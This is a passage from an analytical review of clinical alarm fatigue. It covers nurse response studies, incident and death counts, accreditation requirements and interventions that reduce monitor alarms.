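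Joshi and colleagues did not test whether earlier alarms slowed the nurses, but their figures for each infant allow a rough check. The infants with the most alarms did not get the smallest share of prompt responses, which suggests that the number of alarms alone did not determine how quickly nurses came. Two infants set off more than five critical alarms an hour, and when no nurse was in the room, someone arrived in time for about 17 per cent of one infant's alarms and 28 per cent of the other's. The infant with the fewest alarms had one every 100 minutes and got a prompt response to only about 10 per cent.

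The infants' illnesses fit the pattern of responses better than the number of alarms does. Three infants became acutely ill during the study, two with blood infections (one of whom also had a brain haemorrhage) and one with a severe bowel disease. Nurses responded promptly to between 38 and 48 per cent of these infants' alarms, but to only about 17 per cent for two infants with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen often dips and recovers. Ten infants are too few to rule out an effect of alarm numbers, and the nurses may simply have been closer to the sickest infants. But these differences are what we would expect if nurses considered who was in danger before deciding whether to go.

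### Confirming an alarm is not attending to a patient

The fastest response times come from *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, a study of three Swedish emergency departments. Johansson and colleagues used two months of alarms from the central server to measure how long each alarm lasted before someone confirmed it. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones.

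Staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button on the monitor. They could confirm high-severity alarms only at the bedside, and they confirmed half of them within 11 seconds, which is hardly possible unless they were already close by. The Philadelphia researchers had excluded such cases by timing only alarms that began with nobody in the room. A person at the bedside can also press the button without looking at the patient. A nurse who spends two minutes helping the patient breathe before silencing the monitor will have a slow confirmation time despite responding excellently.

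For low-severity alarms, the measure reflects patient care even less closely. Their sound stops by itself once the reading returns to normal, but the alarm stays open until someone confirms it. A quarter of them stayed open for more than 14 minutes, and some of these had probably gone quiet long before anyone cleared them.

Confirmation times rose very little as alarms became more frequent. The median confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour when the alarm was high-severity, and by one second for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour when it was low-severity. Technical alarms alone varied from about 100 an hour at five in the morning to 350 in the afternoon. By these estimates, that increase of 250 an hour would delay confirmation by about 2 seconds for high-severity alarms and 52 seconds for low-severity ones.

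This is weak evidence against alarm fatigue, though. The departments had more staff on duty during hours with more alarms, which could have hidden an effect of the load on each nurse. The researchers did not know which alarms were false. They also compared busy hours with quiet ones, so they would have missed any lasting effect of working amid frequent alarms for years.

The article's counts are also inconsistent. It reports 42,456 high-severity and 16,885 low-severity alarms, but it also lists 20,787 alarms for moderately low oxygen, which it defines as low-severity. The two totals may have been swapped. If the confirmation times were swapped too, the 11 seconds would belong to the low-severity alarms.

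### How nurses decide

When nurses explain their decisions, they mostly describe judging what an alarm is likely to mean. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports 207 observed responses to alarms by nine nurses at a large American children's hospital. When nurses heard an alarm from outside the room, they decided not to respond or investigate further in 67 per cent of cases. Their most common reason was that something about the situation reassured them, such as the medical team already being in the room. They considered treatment necessary in only 14 of the 207 cases.

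The same logic may explain why Philadelphia nurses responded more slowly when the family was present. A parent can call for help, and can also set off a harmless alarm by picking up the baby. In the Dutch unit, however, many nurses said they respond faster when parents are in the room, perhaps because they don't want the parents to worry.

Of the 62 nurses in that unit, 56 answered a questionnaire from Joshi and colleagues. Most considered critical alarms clinically relevant, but only 23 per cent said they go to the room immediately. The others said they first look at their handheld device, check the signal on another screen, and consider what they know about the infant. More than half wanted to see the signal itself on the device. The researchers regard these answers as consistent with the 26 per cent of alarms that got a prompt response on video, although the 23 per cent is a share of nurses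 and the 26 per cent a share of alarms.

These accounts and the faster responses to lethal rhythms and to children who had recently needed help all favour the explanation that nurses ration their effort. They fit less well with the other three explanations for slow responses, which are habituation to the sound, learned distrust of the device, and overload. Bonafide's team interpreted its 2017 results this way, suggesting that nurses use rules of thumb to make "intuitive judgments about the probability" that an alarm signals a threat to life.

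There is also good evidence that overload slows responses. Philadelphia nurses with one patient responded three times as fast as those with more than two, although a nurse with one patient is also likely to be nearer the room. The Dutch nurses said they respond more slowly while caring for another infant or preparing medication, and that they find this stressful because they don't know whether a colleague has gone instead. In Sweden, Johansson and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors, nurses and assistant nurses, who described ignoring alarms because they were busy, especially when several sounded at once.

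Distrust appears in the Swedish interviews too. A nurse with eight years in emergency care compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf and said that after so many that meant nothing, "you think it is nothing when the alarm goes off." Others believed their colleagues still reacted quickly to the most serious alarms. The interviewers worked in one of the three departments, which may have made the interviewees more candid or more guarded.

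One of the Swedish doctors described a cause that none of the four explanations covers. When the nurse is away, the assistant nurse and the doctor may both ignore the beeping "because they think it's someone else problem". Almost everyone interviewed thought the whole team was responsible for alarms, and nobody was specifically assigned to watch the central screens.

Of the possible explanations, habituation is the hardest for these methods to detect, because a nurse can't report an alarm that she did not notice. The observers in *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* counted only alarms that the nurse spoke about, so the 207 alarms exclude any she had stopped noticing. People also tend to give sensible reasons for what they did, and a nurse who stayed at her desk out of habit may sincerely say that the patient seemed fine. The video evidence that nurses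 reached important alarms quickly is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a single unit.

### Staging an emergency

Real emergencies are too rare for most of these studies, so some researchers stage them on working units without telling the staff when. Kobayashi, Parchuri and colleagues (2012), in *Use of in situ simulation and human factors engineering*, did this in an American hospital's emergency department. An investigator marked an empty treatment room as occupied on the department's computer system and connected a device that fed an artificial ECG into the monitor. For three minutes the monitor showed either ventricular tachycardia at 150 beats a minute or a heart rate of 20. The researchers based the three minutes on the American Heart Association's advice on how soon staff should detect and treat a lethal rhythm.

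Staff detected one of the first 20 staged emergencies, after 70 seconds. There were signs of alarm fatigue. Clinical staff consistently ignored the alarms at the central stations, and other employees who sat nearby sometimes muted them without telling anyone. But the equipment was also in poor condition. Alarm speakers were muted or broken, two of the four computers that ran the system would not start, and the screens were in out-of-the-way places such as hallways. Staff may have missed many of the staged emergencies because they could not realistically have heard or seen the alarms.

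The researchers then repaired the system, moved the speakers and screens to where people worked, restricted red alarms to fewer conditions, and trained the staff. In 20 more tests, staff detected 11 of the emergencies: 8 of 10 tachycardias and 3 of 10 slow heart rates. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms and how much from working loudspeakers.

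The researchers also checked real patients' red alarms during the final two weeks. Of 127 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 124 were false, as were 8 of the 17 for a slow heart rate. If staff had matched their responses to the share of true alarms, as most students did in the laboratory, they would have noticed almost none of the staged tachycardias and about half of the slow rhythms. Instead, they were much better at noticing the tachycardias than the slow rhythms.

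With ten tests of each rhythm, the difference between the two could be due to chance. But detecting 8 of 10 tachycardias is hard to reconcile with probability matching. The staff may have been more alert than usual because they knew about the study from meetings and training, and the first two people to respond to each test received gift certificates. However, a nurse who knew that the room was empty had good reason to ignore its alarm, which would make detection look worse than it is for real patients. A test also counted as detected if someone responded to the alarm at a screen elsewhere without going to the bedside.

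In later simulations, described in *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023) staged alarms for critically low oxygen on children's wards and examined what helped the whole team respond. They identified four sources of resilience, including team-based care and secondary notification, in which the alarm reaches staff by a second route. This is the reverse of the problem the Swedish doctor described, because a patient can get help quickly even if the assigned nurse is busy or misses the alarm, provided that someone else takes responsibility.

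In many American hospitals, the first person to see an alarm is a monitor watcher, who follows many patients' ECGs from a central room and has to contact someone near the patient. Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) staged critical heart rhythms at several hospitals with different monitoring systems and compared how efficiently news of the emergency reached the first person who could respond. A delay can arise before the nurse hears of the alarm, and a study that times only the nurse's response will not include it.

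### What fatigue questionnaires measure

Most researchers rely on questionnaires, perhaps because they are much cheaper than cameras. The Charité scale, which researchers at the Berlin hospital published in 2023, has nine statements, each scored from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 36. Five cover how alarms affect the person, for example through headaches, poorer concentration or confusion. The other four cover how the ward handles alarms, such as whether staff regularly adjust the alarm limits to the patient and whether colleagues respond quickly and appropriately.

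For *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues gave the scale to nurses in five intensive care units at a Munich hospital. Seventy took part, and 59 answered all nine items. They averaged 17.7 points, or 49 per cent of the maximum, which the researchers describe as moderate to high alarm fatigue.

Nearly half of those points came from the four statements about the ward. The item with the highest average, 2.9 out of 4, was the lack of regularly updated instructions on dealing with alarms. That is a fair complaint, and the lack may well contribute to alarm fatigue, but a fully alert nurse who has just started work could make the same complaint. In principle, someone with no symptoms could score 16 points from these items alone, almost the Munich average. The four items also have low internal consistency, a measure of how far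 people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, but these items reached only 0.53, compared with 0.78 for the five items on personal effects.

The Munich nurses also rated their own alarm fatigue from 0 to 100 per cent. Their average rating of 47 per cent was close to the average on the scale, but individual nurses' ratings correlated only moderately with their scale scores (0.52). So the scale measures something that nurses recognise as alarm fatigue, but it also measures much else.

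The survey found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked eight or fewer. Nurses who work more might be expected to have more alarm fatigue if it comes from exposure, but this comparison is too small to tell. The 49 nurses who worked more averaged 18.1 points, and the 9 who worked less averaged 16.1. With groups of this size, the results are compatible with a true average for those who worked more that is anywhere from about 2 points lower to 6 points higher. The comparison by experience is also too small, with 52 nurses who had worked in intensive care for more than a year and 6 who had not.

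Days worked are also only a rough measure of how many alarms a nurse hears. A nurse who works seven days a month on a noisy unit may hear more alarms than a colleague who works twelve on a quiet one. To protect the nurses' anonymity, Hohenwallner and colleagues did not ask which unit they worked on, so they could not compare the scores with alarm counts. Nurses who are bothered most by alarms may also reduce their hours or leave intensive care, so the nurses who work the most may partly be those who tolerate alarms best.

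The most widely used alternative, the Nurses' Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire, also has problems. Hohenwallner and colleagues chose the Charité scale partly because the older questionnaire's developers had not stated its original language or how they translated it.

The main gap in the evidence is the link between a nurse's questionnaire answers and her behaviour. The only Charité item about response speed asks whether the responsible staff in general respond quickly and appropriately, and just 31 per cent of the Munich nurses agreed. They may be right, but their answers don't show whether nurses with high scores respond more slowly. Joshi and colleagues had questionnaires and video from the same Dutch unit, but the questionnaires were anonymous, so they could not match any nurse's answers to her response times.

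## What harm has alarm fatigue done, and what must hospitals do about it?

Studies of response times include too few real emergencies to show how often alarm fatigue harms patients. The evidence of harm comes from investigations of individual deaths and databases of reported incidents. Patients have certainly died while alarms sounded and nobody came, but it is much less clear how many died because staff had heard too many needless alarms.

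### The death at Massachusetts General Hospital

The best-known case is the death of an 89-year-old man at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in January 2010. *Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012), a state newsletter article by three people who worked on quality and safety at the hospital, describes the case. During abdominal surgery the man developed complete heart block, in which signals from the heart's upper chambers no longer reach the lower ones. He recovered well, and doctors planned to implant a pacemaker on the fifth day after the operation. On the fourth day he walked in the hall with a nurse's help and saw his family. Less than an hour after that visit, at about 10:15 a.m., staff found him without a pulse and could not revive him.

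| Signal | What happened that morning |
|---|---|
| Crisis alarm for lethal rhythms (three high beeps, the loudest sound) | Off at the central station |
| Sound on the bedside monitor | Off |
| Message on both screens that the rhythm alarms were off | Visible, but nurses did not recognise it |
| Low-oxygen warning (two lower beeps) | Sounded before the emergency |
| Slow-heart-rate warning (the same two beeps) | Sounded for a long time before staff found him |
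| Three display signs on the unit | Showed the warning, but nurses did not notice |

A man's heart rate fell for 20 minutes before his heart stopped at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to Kowalczyk (2011), who investigated alarm deaths for the Boston Globe. Ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the alarm beeps or seeing the signs. Nurses on the unit told state inspectors that constant alarms had desensitised them. HealthLeaders' *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010) reports that federal inspectors, who had come to the hospital for another reason, concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

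The hospital's analysis lists alarm fatigue as one of seven findings. Most of the others concern the equipment and how well staff understood it. The monitoring system was eight months old. Nurses believed it would always sound an alarm for a lethal rhythm and did not know that anyone could turn that alarm off.

Alarm fatigue probably doesn't explain why the crisis alarm was off. The hospital never found out who had turned it off, or when. An earlier article, *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem* (Kowalczyk, 2010), quoted the hospital's chief nurse, who thought someone might have used the switch during a previous emergency, believing it only paused the alarm. Administrators did not think anyone had turned it off because of the noise.

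Fatigue is a better explanation for the 20 minutes in which nobody responded to the lower-level warning, but there are others. The hospital found that staff could not always hear alarms when a unit was busy. The low-oxygen and low-heart-rate warnings also sounded the same, so a nurse who had heard the first and decided it could wait would not have known from the sound that the heart rate was now falling too. That delay may well have mattered most, because the man needed a pacemaker to protect him from a slow heartbeat.

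The hospital settled with his family for $850,000 (Kowalczyk, 2011, *Alarm Fatigue Lawsuit Over Cardiac Monitor Settled*). It disabled the off switch on about 1,100 monitors, set a minimum volume and assigned nurses to watch the central screens. It also changed some default settings to reduce nuisance alarms. It ran a staff campaign with the theme "Every Alarm Warrants Action", although nurses had just told inspectors that they heard alarms all day.

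### Deaths with a clearer or weaker link

In a case on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, false alarms led more directly to a patient going unwatched. The patient had had a heart attack, and the spikes in his ECG were too small for the monitor's software, so it kept reporting that his heart had stopped. A nurse and a doctor decided to silence all his alarms. Nobody was watching the signals from a central station, and nobody checked on him for about four hours. The nurse then found him dead, probably from a dangerous heart rhythm, although the cause remained unclear. The two clinicians were still noticing the alarms when they chose to silence the unreliable monitor, but they left the patient with no other protection.

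Other deaths that newspapers have linked to alarm fatigue fit the term less well. At Tobey Hospital in Massachusetts in 2008, the battery in an 87-year-old man's heart monitor ran out, and the central screen showed a flat line for more than two hours. The system had no audible alarm for a dying battery, so staff had no sound to ignore. State inspectors noted that his nurse had a "challenging" workload and had not clearly asked for help. The Massachusetts Nurses Association's *State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts* includes the case of a woman whose breathing tube came out while her apparently faulty monitor was sending no alarms to the nurses' station.

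### Where the figure of 566 deaths comes from

The most quoted national figure is 566 deaths, from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Sources disagree about which years the figure covers. An FDA safety message from January 2011, which HCPLive's *Growing Alarm over Alarm Fatigue in Hospitals* reproduces, gives 2005 through 2008. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, gave January 2005 to June 2010 in an April 2013 alert. But the commission's press release for that alert, Joint Commission (2013), refers to more than 560 deaths over four years, which fits the FDA's dates.

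The longer period is probably a mix-up with a different count. Kowalczyk and ECRI, a nonprofit institute that studies the safety of medical technology, found 216 deaths in the FDA's database for exactly those years. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) still dates the 566 deaths to 2005–2010.

The two searches seem to have used different criteria, since the FDA's found more than twice as many deaths over a shorter period. Kowalczyk and ECRI counted manufacturers' reports about patient monitors. The FDA's message refers to "the alarms on monitoring devices" and does not explain how the agency searched. It also counts reports, and a single death can lead to more than one. An earlier search by ECRI found 237 reports for 2002 to 2004. The yearly averages are 79 deaths for that earlier search, 142 for the FDA's, and 39 for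 Kowalczyk and ECRI's. Differences that large probably have more to do with the search methods than with any change in hospitals.

### What the reports say about causes

Kowalczyk's count is the most informative because she read the 216 reports and sorted them by cause. In 49 cases the hospital reported no warning, but the records from the monitor showed that it had worked. Often the alarm was too quiet to hear. In 25 cases staff had silenced the alarm, by accident or on purpose. In 40 the alarm did not sound, usually because staff had set it up wrongly or not turned it on. In nearly 100 the manufacturer could not determine what had happened.

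Alarm fatigue could have contributed to the deaths in the first two groups, about a third of the total, and to an unknown number of the unexplained ones. Most of these conclusions came from manufacturers, who benefit from a finding that the monitor worked and the staff failed. A monitor's log is good evidence that an alarm sounded, but it can't show why nobody came. One log recorded at least 19 alarms for dangerous rhythms over nearly two hours, which staff silenced at the central station without treating the patient. They might have believed the alarms were false, or each might have thought a colleague had gone to the patient.

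The Joint Commission's database of serious incidents recorded 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and 5 in extra care or a longer stay (ECRI, 2013). In more than 60 per cent of the events, someone had wrongly turned the alarm off or it could not be heard everywhere it should have been, according to UCSF's *Battling Alarm Fatigue* (2013). The published figures do not separate cases caused by alarm fatigue, such as a nurse turning off an alarm that has been wrong all night, from cases with other causes, such as a colleague forgetting to turn an alarm back on.

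Hospitals report to this database voluntarily, and it collects the most serious events, so we can't conclude from it that four out of five alarm failures are fatal. Pennsylvania's reporting system also accepts events that did no lasting harm. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Alarm Interventions during Medical Telemetry Monitoring* (2008) describes 277 reports about responses to alarms from telemetry, in which patients wear a small wireless heart monitor. Three of the 277 patients died, a much smaller proportion.

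In a later analysis, *Physiologic Alarm Management*, Lacker (2011) searched the Pennsylvania database for words such as "alarm" and "telemetry" in reports of deaths between June 2004 and December 2010. The search produced 187 reports, but only 35 of the deaths were related to monitor alarms, so a keyword search that nobody checks by hand can greatly overstate the problem. Kowalczyk reports that 28 of the 35 deaths involved a failure by staff, and nine of those 28 involved alarm fatigue. Lacker told her that many of the patients were old and extremely ill, and it was unclear whether a faster response would have saved them.

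### How many deaths might there be?

None of these databases records how many patients were on monitors or how many emergencies staff caught in time, so the counts can't show the risk to a monitored patient or whether that risk is rising. Hospitals extended monitoring from intensive care to ordinary wards during these years, so deaths could have gone up even if the risk for each patient went down. Newspaper coverage may also have prompted more hospitals to report.

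The state figures allow a rough check on underreporting. Pennsylvania has about 4 per cent of the US population, so its 35 deaths in six and a half years would correspond to about 130 a year nationally. Massachusetts has about 2 per cent, and Kowalczyk found at least 15 deaths there in six years that appeared related to missed alarms or monitor problems, which would correspond to about 120 a year. Both estimates are around three times the 39 a year in her national count. They may agree by chance, since the numbers are small and the states probably miss cases too, but they support the common view that national reports leave out most of these deaths.

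If the nine Pennsylvania cases are typical, alarm fatigue was involved in about a quarter of alarm-related deaths, or roughly 30 a year. This estimate is weaker still, because an investigator assigns the cause after the death. Nearly every unit with monitors has frequent needless alarms, so an investigator who looks for alarm fatigue will usually find the conditions for it. To show that alarm fatigue caused these deaths, researchers would have to compare them with similar emergencies on equally noisy units where staff arrived in time, but incident databases contain only the failures.

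Newer work on telemetry mostly supports the view that these deaths have several causes. Shah and Senapati cite an analysis of reported incidents in which people or procedures, rather than the monitoring technology, failed in nearly all the events that ended in severe temporary harm or death. They also cite a finding that human error accounted for 47.1 per cent of all reported telemetry incidents, but that figure includes dead batteries and badly connected leads, which another analyst might call equipment problems. For national deaths they rely on FDA and Joint Commission counts that end in 2012, although their review appeared in June 2026.

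### Burnout and missed care

Alarms may also harm staff, and through them other patients. Researchers have mostly studied this with questionnaires that nurses fill in once, and they report the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Study | Nurses | Alarm fatigue correlated with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Intensive care, China (pooled studies) | Burnout | 0.55 |
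| Zeidabadinejad and colleagues | 219 in intensive care, Iran | Burnout | 0.17 |
| Zeidabadinejad and colleagues | The same nurses | Poor sleep | 0.23 |
| Likos and Tanrıkulu | 175 in newborn and children's intensive care, Türkiye | Reasons for missed care | 0.21 to 0.27 |

The highest figure for the link between alarm fatigue and burnout comes from a meta-analysis, *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* (Wang, Chai and Fan, 2026). The results it combines vary so much that their average means little, and the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.26 to 0.75. The link was much weaker in an Iranian study, *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (Zeidabadinejad, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026). It found that 57.5 per cent of nurses had no alarm fatigue by the questionnaire's scale, while 83.6 per cent slept badly. Most of the bad sleep must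 therefore have other causes, and nearly nine in ten of these nurses worked rotating shifts.

Nurses under 30 in Iran had more alarm fatigue than those aged 40 or over, averaging 11.5 points out of 40 compared with 6.4. If fatigue built up over years of exposure, the older nurses should have scored higher, unless those who suffered most had already left. In the Philadelphia videos, more experienced nurses responded more slowly, so over a career nurses may report less fatigue even as their responses slow.

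The evidence linking alarm fatigue to missed care is weaker than it looks. In a survey by Likos and Tanrıkulu (2026), nurses rated how often they missed various tasks and, separately, the reasons care was missed, such as too few staff or supplies. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* reports correlations only between alarm fatigue and these reasons. Nurses with high alarm fatigue were slightly more likely to blame these problems, which doesn't show that they missed more care. The tasks nurses most often said they "never" did were helping a child to walk and helping with the toilet within five minutes. But three quarters of the nurses worked with newborns, who don't walk or use the toilet, so many of these answers probably describe tasks that did not apply.

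Surveys taken at one time can't show whether alarms exhaust nurses or exhaustion makes the same alarms harder to bear. Short staffing could also cause both the exhaustion and the difficulty with alarms, and a nurse having a bad month may give gloomier answers to every question. Researchers could learn more by following the same nurses while the number of alarms on their units changed.

### What the accreditor requires

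The Joint Commission has tried to solve this problem more than once. In 2002 it reviewed 23 cases in which patients on ventilators died or fell into a coma. In 65 per cent of the cases, staff had not responded to an alarm, had set it wrongly or had not heard it because the volume was low. The Commission made alarm safety one of its national goals in 2004 but dropped it the next year, because visits suggested that hospitals had largely solved the problem. By early 2010, hospital engineers were telling the Commission that staff disconnected speakers or taped over them to escape the noise.

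The April 2013 alert was advisory and recommended that hospitals list the alarm-equipped devices in high-risk areas, decide on default settings, identify situations in which an alarm is unnecessary, adapt limits to individual patients, inspect equipment, and train staff. ECRI, many of whose recommendations the alert adopted, described staff education on alarm settings as the "first and most important step". Two years earlier, Lacker, who worked with ECRI, had called education the "weakest intervention". Both views can be right if staff have to learn how a monitor works before anything else can help, as the Boston case suggests, but knowing the settings does not make false alarms less frequent.

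PSQH's *Alarm Management* describes the binding goal that followed, which took effect in two stages. From January 2014, hospitals had to make alarms a priority and identify the most important ones to manage. From January 2016, they also needed policies for managing those alarms.

In January 2026 a requirement called NPG.01.05.01 replaced this goal. Under the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), a hospital must first identify its most important alarms. It must consider the views of medical staff and clinical departments, the risk to patients if nobody responds or the alarm malfunctions, its own record of incidents, and published guidelines. It must also consider whether an alarm is needed or merely adds to noise and alarm fatigue.

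The hospital then needs written policies for the alarms it has chosen. They must specify which settings are clinically appropriate, when staff may disable an alarm or change its limits, and who may set limits, change them or turn them off. They must also cover how staff monitor and respond to alarms, and how the hospital checks that each alarm is set correctly, works properly and can be noticed.

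These policies directly address alarms that are off or too quiet, which accounted for most of the incidents in the Joint Commission's database. A hospital that followed them would have had to decide who could turn off a crisis alarm, a question nobody at Massachusetts General had known to ask. The requirement does less about false alarms. It doesn't limit how many a monitor may produce, set a maximum response time, or make hospitals measure either.

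The same document has stricter requirements for other processes. A hospital must define how long staff may take to report critical test results and then evaluate whether they report them on time. It must also set goals for moving patients between units, measure the results and act if it misses the goals. The alarm requirement contains nothing similar, so a hospital can comply without counting its alarms.

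Device rules have not filled this gap. The IEC's international standard covers how manufacturers design alarm systems, not how hospitals staff a ward. In 2011 an FDA official told Kowalczyk that the agency had not forced industry-wide changes because it was unclear what they should be. After the Boston death, many safety experts wanted manufacturers to make it impossible to turn off critical alarms. An industry group led by Philips rejected the idea after clinicians objected that they sometimes need quiet to treat the patient whose alarm is sounding.

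## Which changes to monitoring practice cut alarms, and do responses improve?

To reduce alarms, a hospital can monitor fewer patients, improve the signal, widen the alarm limits, delay the alarm sound, fit the limits to each patient, or send alarms to someone who sorts them. Most of these changes do reduce alarms, but researchers have seldom checked whether nurses then respond faster, and the few results so far are discouraging.

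Paine and colleagues found only eight studies of changes to monitoring practice published between 1980 and April 2015, each in a single hospital. Five combined several changes, which makes it impossible to tell how much each change contributed. On one children's ward, for example, alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day after staff widened alarm limits, lengthened alarm delays, replaced electrodes daily and took patients off monitors sooner.

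### Taking patients off monitors

The earliest remedy is to monitor only patients who need it. Much of the evidence concerns infants with bronchiolitis, a common viral infection of the airways. National guidelines discourage continuous oxygen monitoring for those who don't need extra oxygen, and nurses can measure their oxygen saturation at intervals instead.

Hospitals often monitor these infants anyway. *Assessment of Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring in Infants With Bronchiolitis* cites an earlier study in which 46 per cent of infants admitted without extra oxygen were on continuous monitors. It also lists reasons clinicians gave in interviews, including peace of mind, a belief that parents wanted it, fewer staff at night, and being able to take a reading without waking the baby.

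Kern‐Goldberger, Faerber and colleagues (2026), in *Association between clinician team structure and continuous pulse oximetry overuse*, cite earlier measurements of 6.7 alarms an hour when monitoring went against the guidelines and 0.5 when it followed them. The difference is about 149 alarms per infant per day, which would take a nurse about two and a half hours at one minute each.

Mahant and colleagues compared intermittent with continuous monitoring in a randomised trial of infants whose condition had stabilised. The risk of intermittent monitoring is that an infant could get worse between checks without anyone noticing. An editorial on the trial, quoted in Physician's Weekly, concluded that intermittent checks were safe for such infants.

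The Eliminating Monitor Overuse trial, which Bonafide led, studied how hospitals could keep to the existing guidelines. In a six-hospital pilot, education and feedback cut unneeded monitoring from 53 to 22 per cent of observations, but it rose again to 37 per cent after the programme ended. The main trial therefore tested which strategy would make the reduction last, according to its protocol (*Sustainable deimplementation of continuous pulse oximetry monitoring in children hospitalized with bronchiolitis*, by Bonafide, Xiao and colleagues, 2022).

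Researchers randomised whole hospitals to two strategies. Both groups received education and weekly figures comparing hospitals, and observers could ask clinicians why an infant was on an unneeded monitor. The second group also had a guide built into the electronic health record that specified when to stop continuous monitoring. After a few months the researchers withdrew the education and feedback, and measured again the following winter.

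The trial's registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, has included results since February 2026. The main outcome compares how much unneeded monitoring changed in each of the two groups between the first phase and the last. The other outcomes include length of stay, time on oxygen, and whether high-risk patients went without a monitor. Alarm counts and response times are not among the outcomes.

Kern‐Goldberger and colleagues analysed 4,167 observations from the trial's second and third phases, in 36 hospitals. In the observations where they knew which kind of clinician was in charge, 29.1 per cent of the infants were on a monitor they did not need. This rate is well below the pilot's starting level, but the pilot took place in different years and in fewer hospitals. The rate also combines both groups and both phases, so it can't show which strategy lasted better.

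After adjustment, unneeded monitoring was 5.2 percentage points less common when trainee doctors were in charge of daily care, which the researchers estimate would mean 7.7 fewer alarms per patient per day. They had expected trainees to be more cautious than senior doctors and to leave more infants on monitors. Trainees may have less settled habits, but the hospitals and wards that rely on them may also differ in other ways.

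### Monitoring more patients

In contrast, evidence from surgical wards supports continuous monitoring. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Continuous wearable monitoring reduces time with low oxygen after surgery, study finds* (2026) describes a year-long randomised trial in which two units switched between two kinds of monitoring every four weeks. In some periods, staff checked vital signs as usual, typically every four hours. In the others, patients wore a device that recorded their oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure every 15 seconds.

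Among nearly 3,700 patients, those on continuous monitoring spent about 30 fewer minutes with an oxygen saturation below 90 per cent. They also had fewer deaths, transfers to intensive care and calls for a rapid response team, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for any of these differences.

It is unclear how much the 30 minutes matter. Ashish Khanna, who led the trial, argues that even modest spells of low oxygen may affect recovery. But continuous monitoring of infants with bronchiolitis who need no extra oxygen has not improved their outcomes, so detecting more low readings doesn't always help patients.

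Both policies can be right because they concern different patients. An infant who no longer needs oxygen is usually recovering, whereas an adult who has just had surgery may be on painkillers that slow breathing. Monitoring the adult is therefore more likely to catch a dangerous change, and without a monitor, nobody may notice that change for hours if the next check is far off.

Hospitals can monitor more patients without causing many more alarms. In a study reviewed by Paine and colleagues, Taenzer and colleagues (2010) put every patient on a ward on an oxygen monitor with wide alarm limits and a delay. Patients averaged only four alarms a day, about a fortieth of the rate for infants on unneeded monitors. After the hospital added the monitors, emergencies that required a rescue team fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000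 patient-days. The study used other wards as controls but did not randomise them, and it had links to the device industry. Still, it is one of the few studies of alarm settings in which patients did better.

### Fresh electrodes and better sensors

Electrodes dry out and come loose, and worn wires lose the signal. In a before-and-after study reviewed by Paine and colleagues, alarms per bed per day fell by 46 per cent when staff replaced electrodes daily. The researchers did not test whether chance could explain the fall.

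A randomised trial of disposable wires found a smaller effect. Units using them had 29 per cent fewer alarms for a lost or failing signal than units with reusable wires, but about as many from movement and other interference. In San Francisco, technical faults accounted for 31 per cent of all alarms. Even if bad wires caused them all, a 29 per cent cut would remove only 9 per cent of the total. Researchers detected no harm from fresh electrodes or disposable wires, so both are worth trying.

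The effect of better oxygen sensors is harder to judge. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a project at the Mayo Clinic for newborns on extra oxygen. Staff aimed to keep oxygen saturation between 90 and 95 per cent, and the monitor sounded whenever the reading left that range for more than ten seconds. The team tried to reduce yellow oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves. During an hour of observation, 128 of 131 such alarms had needed no action.

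Over five rounds of changes, these alarms fell from 14 to 5 per infant per hour. Four of the rounds used the same limits, 88 and 97 per cent, and differed only in the sensor and in how long a low reading had to last before the alarm sounded.

| Delay for low readings | Alarms per hour, old sensor | Alarms per hour, new sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 | 8 |
| 20 seconds | 6 | 8 |

There were fewer alarms with the new sensor at the shorter delay and more at the longer one, so on average it made no difference. These figures don't support McCauley and colleagues' suggestion that the sensor may have reduced false alarms. Each figure covers only 30 days of patient data, and a different mix of infants could easily account for a difference of two alarms an hour. After the project, the unit went back to the old sensor, and the rate stayed at 6 alarms an hour.

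### Wider limits

In the first round at the Mayo Clinic, the team moved the limits from 90 and 95 per cent to 88 and 97, and alarms fell from 14 to 10 an hour. Many readings cross a limit only slightly, so a small change can remove many alarms. Telemetry units have reported larger effects. Paine and colleagues describe one where, after staff widened the limits and changed the priority of some alarms, audible alarms fell by 89 per cent without an increase in adverse events.

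A wider limit also removes some useful warnings. The best evidence is a 1997 trial by Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, also in the review, which randomised recovery-room patients to an alarm that sounded when oxygen saturation fell below 90 per cent or one that sounded below 85 per cent. The lower limit produced 61 per cent fewer alarms. But 6 per cent of the patients with that limit had a true spell of low oxygen lasting more than a minute, compared with 2 per cent of those with the higher limit.

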